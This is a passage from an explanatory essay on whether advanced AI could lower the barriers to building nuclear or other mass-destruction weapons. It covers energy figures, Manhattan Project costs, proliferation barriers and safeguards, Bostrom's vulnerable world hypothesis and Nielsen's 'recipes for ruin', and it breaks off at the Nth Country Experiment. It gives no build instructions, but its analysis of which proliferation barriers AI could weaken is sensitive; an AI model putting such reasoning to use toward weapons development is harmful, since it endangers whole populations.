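# Could AI make weapons of nuclear scale or worse easier to build, and could it help defend against them?

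## How powerful nuclear weapons are and why so few states have them

Nuclear weapons take their energy from the nuclei of atoms. Ordinary explosives take theirs from the chemical bonds between atoms and release millions of times less for the same weight. The United States exploded the first nuclear device in a desert test in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more the following month. Nine states now have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the yearly count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the world total at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

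Only nine states have nuclear weapons, even though the technology is eighty years old and its basic physics is in textbooks. This is largely because the materials are hard to make and the plants that make them are hard to hide. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might lower these barriers, or help someone discover a new nuclear-scale weapon, meaning any weapon whose single use releases energy, or does damage, comparable to a nuclear explosion. It might also help people prevent, detect or survive an attack. How much weight either possibility deserves depends on what makes nuclear weapons hard to build.

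### Energy per kilogram

An explosion happens when stored energy turns into heat so fast, and in so small a space, that nothing nearby can contain the hot gas. The energy released is usually measured in tonnes of TNT, a common military explosive. By convention, a tonne of TNT equals about 4.2 billion joules. A kiloton is a thousand tonnes, or about 4.2 trillion joules, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons.

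TNT stores less energy per kilogram than cookies or petrol. Muller's *Energy and Power*, a university textbook chapter, gives a measured value of 2.7 million joules per kilogram for TNT, 21 million for chocolate chip cookies (about eight times as much) and 42 million for petrol. Part of the gap arises because cookies and petrol need oxygen from the air, whose weight the figures leave out, while TNT contains everything it needs. But the main reason TNT is better for demolishing buildings is that it releases its energy much faster, with a gram taking about a millionth of a second.

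Nuclear explosions are also fast, and their fuel holds far more energy. In fission, a heavy nucleus such as that of uranium-235 splits in two, while in fusion two light nuclei join. Either way, the products weigh slightly less than what went in, and the missing mass appears as energy according to Einstein's formula E = mc², where c is the speed of light. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives the full energy of one kilogram of mass as 90,000 trillion joules. Every reaction in the table below releases some fraction of that amount.

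| Source of the energy | Share of the mass that becomes energy | Joules per kilogram | TNT equivalent of one kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNT (by convention) | about 1 part in 20 billion | 4.2 million | 1 kilogram |
| Fission of uranium-235 | about 0.1% | 82 trillion | about 20 kilotons |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen | about 0.4% | 340 trillion | about 80 kilotons |
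| Annihilation of matter with antimatter | 100% | 90,000 trillion | about 21,500 kilotons |

Antimatter consists of particles that match those of ordinary matter but carry the opposite charge. When the two meet, both vanish and all their mass turns into energy. The figure in the last row is based on the combined weight of both. Counting only the antimatter's weight doubles the figure, which is how Physics Today's *Are antimatter bombs for real* arrives at about 19 megatons for a pound of antimatter. No such quantity exists. CERN estimates that running its antimatter facility non-stop for a year would produce less than a trillionth of a gram.

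Nuclear weapons have already achieved most of the proportional gain in energy per kilogram shown in this table. Fission releases about 20 million times as much as TNT. Complete annihilation would release about 1,100 times as much as fission, and a weapon that draws only on the mass it carries can't exceed that.

### What one kiloton does to a city

*Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation*, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's handbook for local emergency services, compares a one-kiloton explosion to the one in the port of Beirut in August 2020, when about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate blew up in a warehouse. According to *Beirut Port Blast*, an account of how a nearby hospital coped, 204 people died, more than 6,500 were injured and about 300,000 lost their homes, at least temporarily. *Beirut Ammonium Nitrate Explosion* puts the damage to infrastructure at over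 $10 billion. The size of the blast is less certain. *Yield estimation of the 2020 Beirut explosion* (Pilger, Gaebler and colleagues, 2021) combined seismic, underwater, acoustic and satellite radar records to estimate a range of 0.13 to 2 kilotons. A yield of 0.8 to 1.1 kilotons best explained the damage close to the port.

A one-kiloton nuclear explosion in the same place would have been worse than the Beirut explosion, because it would have added nuclear radiation, fallout and much more intense heat. FEMA describes the effects of a 10-kiloton nuclear explosion at ground level. The flash can temporarily blind people up to ten miles away. A fireball about a quarter of a mile across gives off a pulse of heat within the first few seconds, and radiation in the first minute adds to the casualties out to about a mile. The blast wave follows. An explosion this close to the ground also sweeps up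 thousands of tons of dirt, which mixes with radioactive debris and comes down as fallout. People downwind can avoid much of the dose by staying indoors, which FEMA thinks could spare hundreds of thousands of people from significant exposure.

CDC's *IND Detonation Predicted Damage Response and Dangerous Fallout Zones*, a map from the US public health agency, shows how far damage from the same 10 kilotons would reach in an example city. ("IND" stands for improvised nuclear device.) Severe damage extends to 1.0 kilometre, an area where 28,900 people live. Moderate damage extends to 1.8 kilometres and light damage to 4.2. Blast distances grow roughly with the cube root of the energy, so one kiloton would reach a little under half as far. Severe damage would then extend to about half a kilometre, enough to wreck a city centre but leave most of the city standing.

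### The energy is cheap

Energy is cheap even at the scale of a nuclear explosion, so it doesn't explain why nuclear weapons are expensive. The physicist Michael Nielsen showed this with a short calculation in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). A kiloton is just over 4 trillion joules and a kilowatt-hour is almost 4 million, so a kiloton is a little over a million kilowatt-hours. At a wholesale price of about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs roughly $50,000, the price of a new car. The calculation only gives a sense of scale, because nobody can turn purchased electricity into a nuclear-sized explosion.

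Actual weapons can be cheaper still. Nielsen uses the example of the B83, an American bomb with a yield of up to 1.2 megatons. A Brookings study estimated that each one cost $4.9 million in 1996 dollars, including research, development and testing but not later operations. In 2023 dollars that is about $8,000 per kiloton, roughly a sixth of the price of the same energy as electricity. A bomb can cost less than the energy it releases because that energy is already in the nuclei, and the maker pays only for a way to release it. The B83 figure understates what a newcomer would pay, since the United States had built its nuclear industry decades before.

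### What is expensive

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, shows what a country starting from nothing had to pay for. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down $1.89 billion of spending to the end of 1945, about $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium (raised its share of uranium-235), cost $1.19 billion with their supporting facilities. The plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, cost $390 million, and the design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, cost $74 million.

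In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) concludes from these accounts that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Some 80% of the money went on plants to produce fissile material, the kinds of uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction, while Los Alamos got 4%. Nearly three-quarters of all spending went on what Wellerstein takes to be construction and other one-off costs, and the rest on operations. He estimates that about 130,000 people worked on the project, roughly one American in a thousand. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, similarly told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

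Wellerstein also uses wartime Germany to make his case. German physicists were behind on several points and wrong on others, but their understanding was not hopelessly far off. Germany never had the industrial programme needed to build a bomb, and that mattered much more than whether Werner Heisenberg, its leading nuclear physicist, had every detail of the chain reaction right.

The 80% is a share of spending, which is a poor measure of how rare something is. Los Alamos was cheap partly because a few exceptional people cost less than a few enormous buildings. The figure also comes from the first attempt, by a country in a hurry that paid for several ways of making material at once because it did not know which would work. A later programme might divide its budget differently. A rich state can afford a project of this size, but a terrorist group cannot. Brookings puts the project's cost up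 to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, compared with $64 billion for American tanks and $3.3 trillion for the American war effort as a whole.

### The barriers, and what they consist of

Obtaining the material is the most expensive of the seven obstacles to building a usable weapon. A government or group has to overcome them in roughly this order.

A state or group must want nuclear weapons enough to bear the cost and risk. This political barrier is easy to overlook. Germany and Japan have had the industry and scientists for decades and have not built a bomb. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) uses a distinction from earlier scholars, who held that proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to states or groups that did not have them, requires willingness as well as opportunity. The two can affect each other. For example, a government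 that has always thought a bomb too difficult to build may start to want one once it looks feasible.

The next barrier is obtaining fissile material, and it is mainly a physical one. Producing the material takes large installations, specialised equipment and time, so theoretical skill alone is not enough.

Design knowledge is an intellectual barrier, and so, for the most part, is the need for skilled people, although some of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that it comes from practice and from other people and that written instructions do not fully convey it. Wellerstein points out that the physics was never well guarded. Physicists around the world knew about chain reactions and critical mass before Hiroshima, so the official American account of 1945 concentrated on physics. It left out the hard parts, which were the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering know-how of the plants.

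A designer who wants to be sure that a weapon works has to test it. Testing involves both kinds of barrier, since its purpose is knowledge but the test is a physical event that other countries can detect. Pilger and colleagues report that an international network of monitoring stations consistently detected North Korea's underground tests, and that its low-frequency sound detectors picked up the roughly one-kiloton Beirut explosion as far away as Ivory Coast and the Azores.

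Delivering a weapon is also a physical problem, and even experienced states can fail at it. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), Russia's new Sarmat intercontinental missile is more than eight years behind schedule, and far more of its test launches have failed than succeeded. Russia has been building such missiles since the 1950s. A small group would not need an intercontinental missile, so this barrier is lower for it.

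The last barrier, secrecy, applies throughout. Anyone who builds a weapon against the wishes of other states must hide the work until it is finished or finish before anyone can stop it. The work is physically hard to hide because producing the material requires large facilities or gives off detectable emissions. Allison and Herzog describe three strategies that states have followed, using terms from the political scientist Vipin Narang. "Hedging" states build up a legal civilian nuclear industry and put off the decision about weapons, "hiding" states work in secret, and "sprinting" states go as fast as they can and accept that others will see. A government's choice depends largely on how likely it thinks detection is.

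AI supplies knowledge, but it might lower the physical barriers to building nuclear weapons as well as the intellectual ones. Making the material is a physical task, but its difficulty depends on the methods people know, and the know-how left out of the official account of 1945 was about production. A physical barrier may remain because no easier method exists or because nobody has found one yet, and the two cases look the same from the outside.

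### The treaty, the inspectors and the spies

The international system for preventing proliferation focuses on nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five members that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) promise to work towards disarmament, and all other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Members without weapons accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Inspectors visit declared sites, install seals and cameras, and review operating records. National intelligence services also collect satellite images and intercepted communications, which governments often share with the IAEA. Allison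 and Herzog recount that the system's weak point became clear in 1991, when Iraq was found to have run an extensive secret programme, largely at undeclared sites. This led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in states that consent to it.

On the available record, the system has worked fairly well. Allison and Herzog judge that detection still has a meaningful lead over concealment. The politics around the system are in worse shape. The treaty's members meet every few years to review it, and SIPRI notes that the conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to close without an agreed final document. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had expired that February with nothing to replace it. The states without nuclear weapons accepted the treaty partly in exchange for progress on disarmament.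 The less progress they see, the less reason they have to keep forgoing weapons, and inspections cannot protect that motive.

### Three ways for things to get worse

A "worse" nuclear threat than today's could mean that each weapon releases more energy, that there are more weapons, or that more people can build one. These changes have different causes and call for different countermeasures, but people often conflate them when they make claims about AI and weapons.

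Within the range of known weapons, more energy per weapon matters less than any other change, though it is the one people tend to imagine. Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, put the Hiroshima bomb at about 15 kilotons, give or take 3. A B83 bomb at its full 1.2 megatons releases eighty times as much energy, but its blast reaches only about four times as far, because blast radius grows with the cube root of energy. The Soviet Union tested a weapon of about 50 megatons in 1961, and no state has exploded a larger one since. Extra energy would make a major difference again only at a far larger scale, such as that of the asteroid impact at the end of the Cretaceous period. By Muller's figures, that impact released more than a hundred million megatons, over ten thousand times the American and Soviet arsenals together.

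More weapons would mean larger arsenals in states that already have them. Kristensen and Korda find that the world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States, which own almost 86% of all warheads, are taking apart old ones. The number available for use in military stockpiles rose by about 130 in a year to roughly 9,745. China's arsenal grew from around 600 warheads to around 620. SIPRI estimates that North Korea has assembled about 60 warheads and has fissile material for at least 30 more, which shows that the size of a small arsenal closely follows the supply of material.

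The largest break with the past would be if more people could build such a weapon, and the danger would depend greatly on who they were. A state can pay for plants, employ thousands of specialists and keep at it for decades. It also has territory, a population and a government that wants to survive, all of which other states can threaten. A small group has little of this. It cannot build an industry, so the material barrier stops it more firmly than it stops a state, but if it got past that barrier, the threat of retaliation might not deter it. A tool that lets a few dozen people do what previously took a government therefore poses a different danger from one that saves a government five years on a programme it could have completed anyway.

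"AI" covers an equally wide range. Present AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, already do expert-level work in mathematics, programming and parts of the natural sciences. Allison and Herzog point out that companies have a commercial reason to make general-purpose models good at all of science, so skills that a weapons programme could use improve even without customer demand for them. Researchers can test what these models know and how much they help. Superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, might find a production method or a physical effect that no human has thought of. It would still have to work within the laws of physics, and someone or something would still have to build the result. Researchers can't test superintelligence yet, so claims about what it could do have to be based on what physics and engineering allow.

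## The argument that science may hold a cheap way to mass destruction

Nuclear weapons are rare because fissile material is hard to make. That difficulty is a fact of nature, which physicists learned only by investigating. They might instead have discovered an easy way to cause mass destruction, and future research still might. The philosopher Nick Bostrom built a general argument about technology on this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), and Nielsen has developed it in a series of essays. If the argument is sound, AI that speeds up science could be dangerous even if it never helps anyone build the weapons that exist today.

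### Easy nukes

Bostrom starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who read in a newspaper on 12 September 1933 that Ernest Rutherford, often regarded as the father of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Turning that idea into a bomb took the Manhattan Project. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had taken only a piece of metal, some glass and a battery. No such device could work, but in 1933 nobody knew enough to rule it out.

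In this imaginary history Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but he can persuade other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why, which spreads the secret further. If he convinces the American government to ban nuclear physics, universities close their departments, and some of the displaced students guess the reason. Scientists abroad make the same discovery independently. Banning the ingredients is no easier, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists, people with grudges and people who only want to see what happens would destroy many cities. In his optimistic version, civilisation survives through constant surveillance, police raids and on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials. Order collapses in his pessimistic version until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns whenever people relearn how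 to make glass and electricity.

The danger depends greatly on how easy the weapon is to make. Bostrom thinks civilisation would plainly be in danger if anyone could make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, although a well-funded terrorist group would be much more dangerous than it is now.

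Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. If each explosion killed 28,900 people, the number in the severe-damage zone of the CDC's 10-kiloton example, it would take more than 40,000 explosions to kill 1.2 billion. The economic threshold might be reached with far fewer explosions, since people would flee the cities and trade would stop. Even so, a nuclear weapon that is only somewhat easier to build doesn't meet Bostrom's standard, which requires a weapon that is very easy to make or does far more damage with each use.

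### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some, like nuclear weapons, have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because a technology can't be un-invented.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point gain capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present world order, and he defines it by three features:

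- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It lacks a reliable way to make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

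The word "unless" means that civilization could survive even if the hypothesis is true. Bostrom discusses how, focusing mainly on much stronger policing and global governance, along with differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones). He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

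Easy nukes are an example of Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. His other types don't depend on people with such unusual motives. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have strong incentives to use destructive power, as in a Cold War where each side could track the other's missile submarines and escape retaliation by striking first. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each do slight damage for ordinary reasons such as money, and the total is devastating, as in a much worse version of global warming. A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk that leads to devastation by accident, even though the people involved cooperate and mean well. His example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet, though the published analyses give this a negligible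 chance.

AI could play a part in any of these types. The worry about a cheap weapon is a Type-1 worry, and evidence against it is not evidence against the other types. Even if only governments can build the worst weapons, they may still use them.

### Recipes for ruin and the friendly world

*Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) uses the phrase "recipe for ruin" for a simple, cheap and immensely destructive technology that is nearly impossible to govern. To explain the idea, Nielsen imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000, a spare month and easy instructions could, without arousing suspicion, build a device that destroys the world. The answer depends on the laws of physics and the tools people already have, not on AI. Whether a superintelligence could find the instructions is a different question. Nielsen separates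 the two because people who argue about superintelligence tend to get stuck on how godlike it would be and never ask whether there is anything to find.

Nielsen's worry is narrower than Bostrom's. Nielsen (2025) acknowledges in *ASI existential risk* that Bostrom's black ball could be expensive and difficult to make, while a recipe for ruin has to be cheap and easy.

Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis. On this view, it is extremely unlikely that anyone will attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. Nielsen deliberately avoided defining it as the denial of Bostrom's hypothesis, so someone can hold neither view, for example by expecting a technology that gives civilisation an even chance of surviving. Nielsen says he believed in a friendly world for most of his life, and he suspects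 that many technologists still do without ever having had to defend the belief.

Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time rather than whether a recipe for ruin exists. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but couldn't threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. This is a better question to ask about AI, because AI could make the world more or less vulnerable even if no such recipe exists.

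### The argument in five premises

Put together, Bostrom's and Nielsen's reasoning comes to this:

1. A cheap and simple method of mass destruction is physically possible.
2. Research will find it.
3. The method will spread to many people.
4. Enough of those people will use it to devastate civilisation.
5. No countermeasure will come in time.

If all five hold, devastation follows. Nielsen lists the denials of the first four as what we have to hope for: that no recipe exists, that a superintelligence can't find it, that model safeguards keep people from learning it, and that nobody who learns it will want to use it or be able to. He has strong doubts about all of them.

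The argument needs all five premises to be true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 33%. At 50% each, the conclusion gets about 3%. But these figures cover a single method. Physics, chemistry, biology and computing might each contain several candidates, and a civilisation fails if it leaves even one unblocked, so the overall risk could be higher than the figures suggest.

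### What AI changes

AI could affect the first premise even though it can't change the laws of physics, because what counts as cheap and simple depends on what people already have. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that the same technology can be catastrophic in one setting and harmless in another. A germ that devastates one population may do nothing to an immune one, and long-range missiles pose a different threat if an effective missile shield already exists. By the same reasoning, if AI made automated laboratories and factories common, it could make an expensive method cheap.

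The largest effect is on the second premise. Nielsen thinks a superintelligence might quickly uncover recipes that people would otherwise have found only after centuries, or never. He also thinks no one could build an AI that makes only safe discoveries, because "deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use". His main example is quantum mechanics. The understanding of matter it gave physicists led to semiconductors, new materials and much of modern molecular biology, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons, so they could hardly have had the benefits alone.

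This argument gives good reason to expect that AI-driven science will produce some dangerous knowledge, but much weaker reason to expect that the resulting weapons will be cheap to build. Quantum mechanics helped produce the atomic bomb, but building it took the Manhattan Project. Nielsen himself treats it as an empirical question whether deeper understanding does more good or more harm in our universe.

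Nielsen argues that resources and experiments limit discovery, as well as intelligence. Physicists could not have found the Higgs boson without a very large and expensive particle accelerator, however clever they were. Theory alone would never have revealed that human bodies use DNA, because that depends on accidents of evolution. A superintelligence would get furthest by thought alone in fields where people have accurate theories but have not worked out all their consequences. Much of established physics fits that description better than biology does. But physicists have spent eighty years looking for weapons there, so any still undiscovered, if they exist, are hard to find.

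AI could strengthen the third premise by explaining a method to people who could not have pieced it together from the scientific literature. Model safeguards weaken the premise, but Nielsen considers them unstable because armed forces, open-source groups and others will draw the line between safe and dangerous knowledge in different places. On the fourth premise, AI has no obvious tendency to make people want mass destruction, but it could give those who already want it the skills to cause it.

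On the fifth premise, AI could help either side. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences of opinion about AI risk, reconstructs an argument made by five of the speakers it covers. They argue that humanity already faces threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, that advanced AI could identify and neutralise them, and that AI is therefore more likely to prevent self-destruction than to cause it. For that conclusion to hold, someone must not only design a defence but also pay for it, build it and install it before the attack. If AI speeds up discovery more than construction and politics, there will be less time to put defences in place, even as their designs improve.

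### The arithmetic of many actors

The fourth premise can be true even if almost everyone is peaceful. Suppose that *n* people or groups could each carry out an attack, and that each has an independent chance *p* of doing so in a given year. The chance that none of them attacks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In the table, *p* is 1 in 10,000.

| Actors able to attack | Chance of at least one attack in a year | Chance of at least one attack in ten years |
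|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | more than 99.9% |

Each actor is equally restrained in every row. An attack within a decade goes from very unlikely to nearly certain only because more people have the means to carry one out.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is an assumption that history can't confirm. The nine nuclear states have held their weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years since Nagasaki without using one in war. That record fits a chance of 1 in 10,000 per state per year, but it would also have had about a one-in-twenty chance of occurring if the true figure were 60 times higher. States are also a poor guide to small groups, which have less to fear from retaliation. And actors aren't really independent, since one attack might inspire imitators, as Bostrom expects, or provoke a crackdown that stops the next one.

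If a weapon destroys only a city, ending civilisation would also take many attacks. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no threat of punishment would deter, which would be over 8,000 people today. If each of them could destroy a city, their uncoordinated attacks would together be more than civilisation could bear.

Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how powerful the weapon would be. It might let one person kill a million people, a billion, or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to more than a thousand. Halving the number of would-be attackers prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one.

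### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo, founded in 1987, shows that the apocalyptic residual is real. Nielsen recounts that by the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, many of them educated people in their twenties and thirties, including some with real scientific expertise. Its leaders predicted that a nuclear war between the United States and Japan would set off the destruction of most of humanity, and that members would be among the few survivors. After failing to win political power in 1990, they turned from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. They set up chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium. According to the historian Charles Townshend, police raids found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people.

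The cult's attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands. This supports the claim about motive, since a wealthy, organised group wanted to cause mass death and wasn't deterred. But the case also suggests that motive isn't enough. Aum had money, scientists and years of freedom to work, and it still fell far short of its aims. It lacked competence, which Nielsen fears AI will supply. The case is also unusual. Most of the cult's own members didn't know about the weapons, and Nielsen concedes that groups with apocalyptic aims are mostly not very capable.

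### Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin

The simplest objection to the first premise is that, after centuries of science, nobody has found a recipe for ruin. Nielsen agrees that none is known today, but replies that one would look impossible until someone understood the science behind it.

To show this, Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin, inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the planet's inhabitants have never seen one. But a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the magnesium. It would then burn hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide and keep burning with the oxygen released, so the fire could spread across the sand and consume everything in its path. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect the danger until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and after that anyone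 could start the fire. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example doesn't depend on the details.

The imaginary planet burns because its sand holds energy, which the spark only releases. A weapon that worked this way would not be limited to the energy a bomb can get from its own mass. The first premise is therefore most plausible if our surroundings on Earth hold energy that something small could release. Fire in forests and cities is the known example. Whether there are others is a question for physics, chemistry and biology, and can't be settled by imagining a planet.

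Nielsen's historical example is Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War. Leahy said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." He had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and knew the navy's weapons well. But his expertise misled him because it covered chemical explosives, and the bomb worked on a different principle.

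Even experts in the relevant field can be wrong. Nielsen recalls that the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected about 6 megatons and got 15 because they had misjudged one nuclear reaction. Both cases show that experts can underestimate how much energy a weapon will release, but not that such a weapon can be cheap to build. The bomb Leahy dismissed came from one of the most expensive projects of the war. A better precedent for a recipe for ruin would be a weapon that surprised experts and cost very little to build.

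Nielsen gives two reasons why there isn't better evidence. If people can already describe a route to catastrophe, then finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. And anyone who proved that a recipe for ruin exists would make the world more dangerous. These are good reasons not to demand a worked example, but someone who was wrong could give them too. That leaves mostly intuition, which Nielsen finds varies with training. Many of the scientists he has spoken to who take a broad view of technology find recipes for ruin plausible, while he suspects that economists often don't.

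### Survival so far

Another objection is that humanity has survived every discovery it has made. A stronger version is that if nature allowed an easy catastrophe, it would already have happened by chance. People make this argument about ice-nine, a fictional form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-nine is solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more ice-nine, so a single crystal would freeze the oceans. They argue that no such crystal can exist, because the oceans have been mixing for billions of years and are still liquid.

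Nielsen answers that only a tiny fraction of the possibilities ever arise by chance. Suppose a dangerous crystal seed needed 100 molecules in one exact arrangement, and each molecule could sit in ten different ways. There would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements. The oceans contain about 5 × 10⁴⁶ water molecules. If every one of them had taken part in a new arrangement a trillion times a second for four billion years, they would have tried fewer than 10⁷⁷, less than one in 10²³ of the total. Someone who understood water deeply could go straight to the promising cases. Nielsen doesn't think destabilising forms of matter are likely. He argues that new weapons generally come from searches guided by understanding, and that we can infer little about what such a search would find from what has happened by chance.

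This reply works against arguments from random mixing, but it is much weaker where nature has already produced the same conditions many times, as cosmic rays have with high-energy collisions. Its strength also depends on how unlikely the dangerous arrangement is to form by chance, because a material that forms easily would have formed long ago.

The human record is harder to interpret. Bostrom attributes our survival to luck, and nobody would be here to discuss the record if we hadn't survived. But Nielsen points to a trend that this doesn't explain. Over the past four centuries, science and technology have greatly increased what one person can do, yet violence between people has fallen. If giving more people more power led directly to more destruction, violence should have risen. Nielsen credits growing cooperation, shared norms and better institutions for the decline. This is evidence for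 a friendly world, although it comes from a period in which no individual could destroy a city.

### Institutions that adapt

Nielsen thinks the best objection is to the fifth premise. Societies usually allow new technology and deal with problems as they appear. They protected the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol and slowed the spread of nuclear weapons with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they could use advanced AI to help with the next problem. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance to prevent it.

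Nielsen replies that a sudden advance may leave no time to adapt. Bostrom illustrates this with the Cold War. The danger was widely recognized, yet arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads, and decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. But if a laboratory published a result and someone else then posted an easy way to misuse it, governments might have only hours or days to respond.

Anyone can start a fire for nothing, but cities have survived by adapting to the danger. Nielsen cites an estimate that in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection and lost $55 billion to fire, together about 1.9% of its economy. Much of that protection is built into buildings, and people developed it over thousands of years. A society can therefore live with a cheap and destructive technology if it has time to adapt and the damage from each use stays limited.

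Institutions also succeeded with nuclear weapons because inspectors and governments had a scarce material to guard. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, worried that a crude bomb could be alarmingly simple, and he told the writer John McPhee that he didn't want to describe how to make one. Fifty years later, no terrorist group has built one, as far as anyone knows. Nielsen attributes this to the shortage of fissile material, which the nuclear states still control fairly well. Easy nukes would have required only glass, metal and batteries, which are too common to guard.

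## Which barriers to a nuclear weapon AI could lower

AI can most obviously lower the knowledge barriers to building a nuclear weapon. How much that would matter depends on what knowledge weapon builders lack, and on whether that lack is what has stopped them. The answer may be different for a state than for a small group, because only a state can build its own plants.

### Written and tacit knowledge

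MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons. Sociologists already used this distinction for science in general. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. Explicit knowledge "can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can store and copy it in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Riding a bicycle is the usual example, since most people can do it but few can explain how.

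Some skill is tacit only because nobody has written it down or because those who have it keep it secret. An AI system could help experts record such skill and could then teach it to others. Other tacit skill depends on hands and eyes trained by years of practice, which a better explanation doesn't replace.

What counts as tacit also changes over time. Dennis's 2013 paper on weapons of mass destruction, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives two examples from ordinary science. In the 1930s physicists at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but other laboratories often couldn't build one without hiring somebody who had worked on one at Berkeley. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only for the one technician in each laboratory who had "golden hands". Manufacturers then built that skill into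 a machine that laboratories now buy, so a barrier of tacit knowledge can fall even if nobody ever puts the skill into words.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s American analysts worried about which country would get the bomb next, which they called the "Nth country". The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to test how far such a country could get towards a bomb without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, has reconstructed what happened from heavily censored records.

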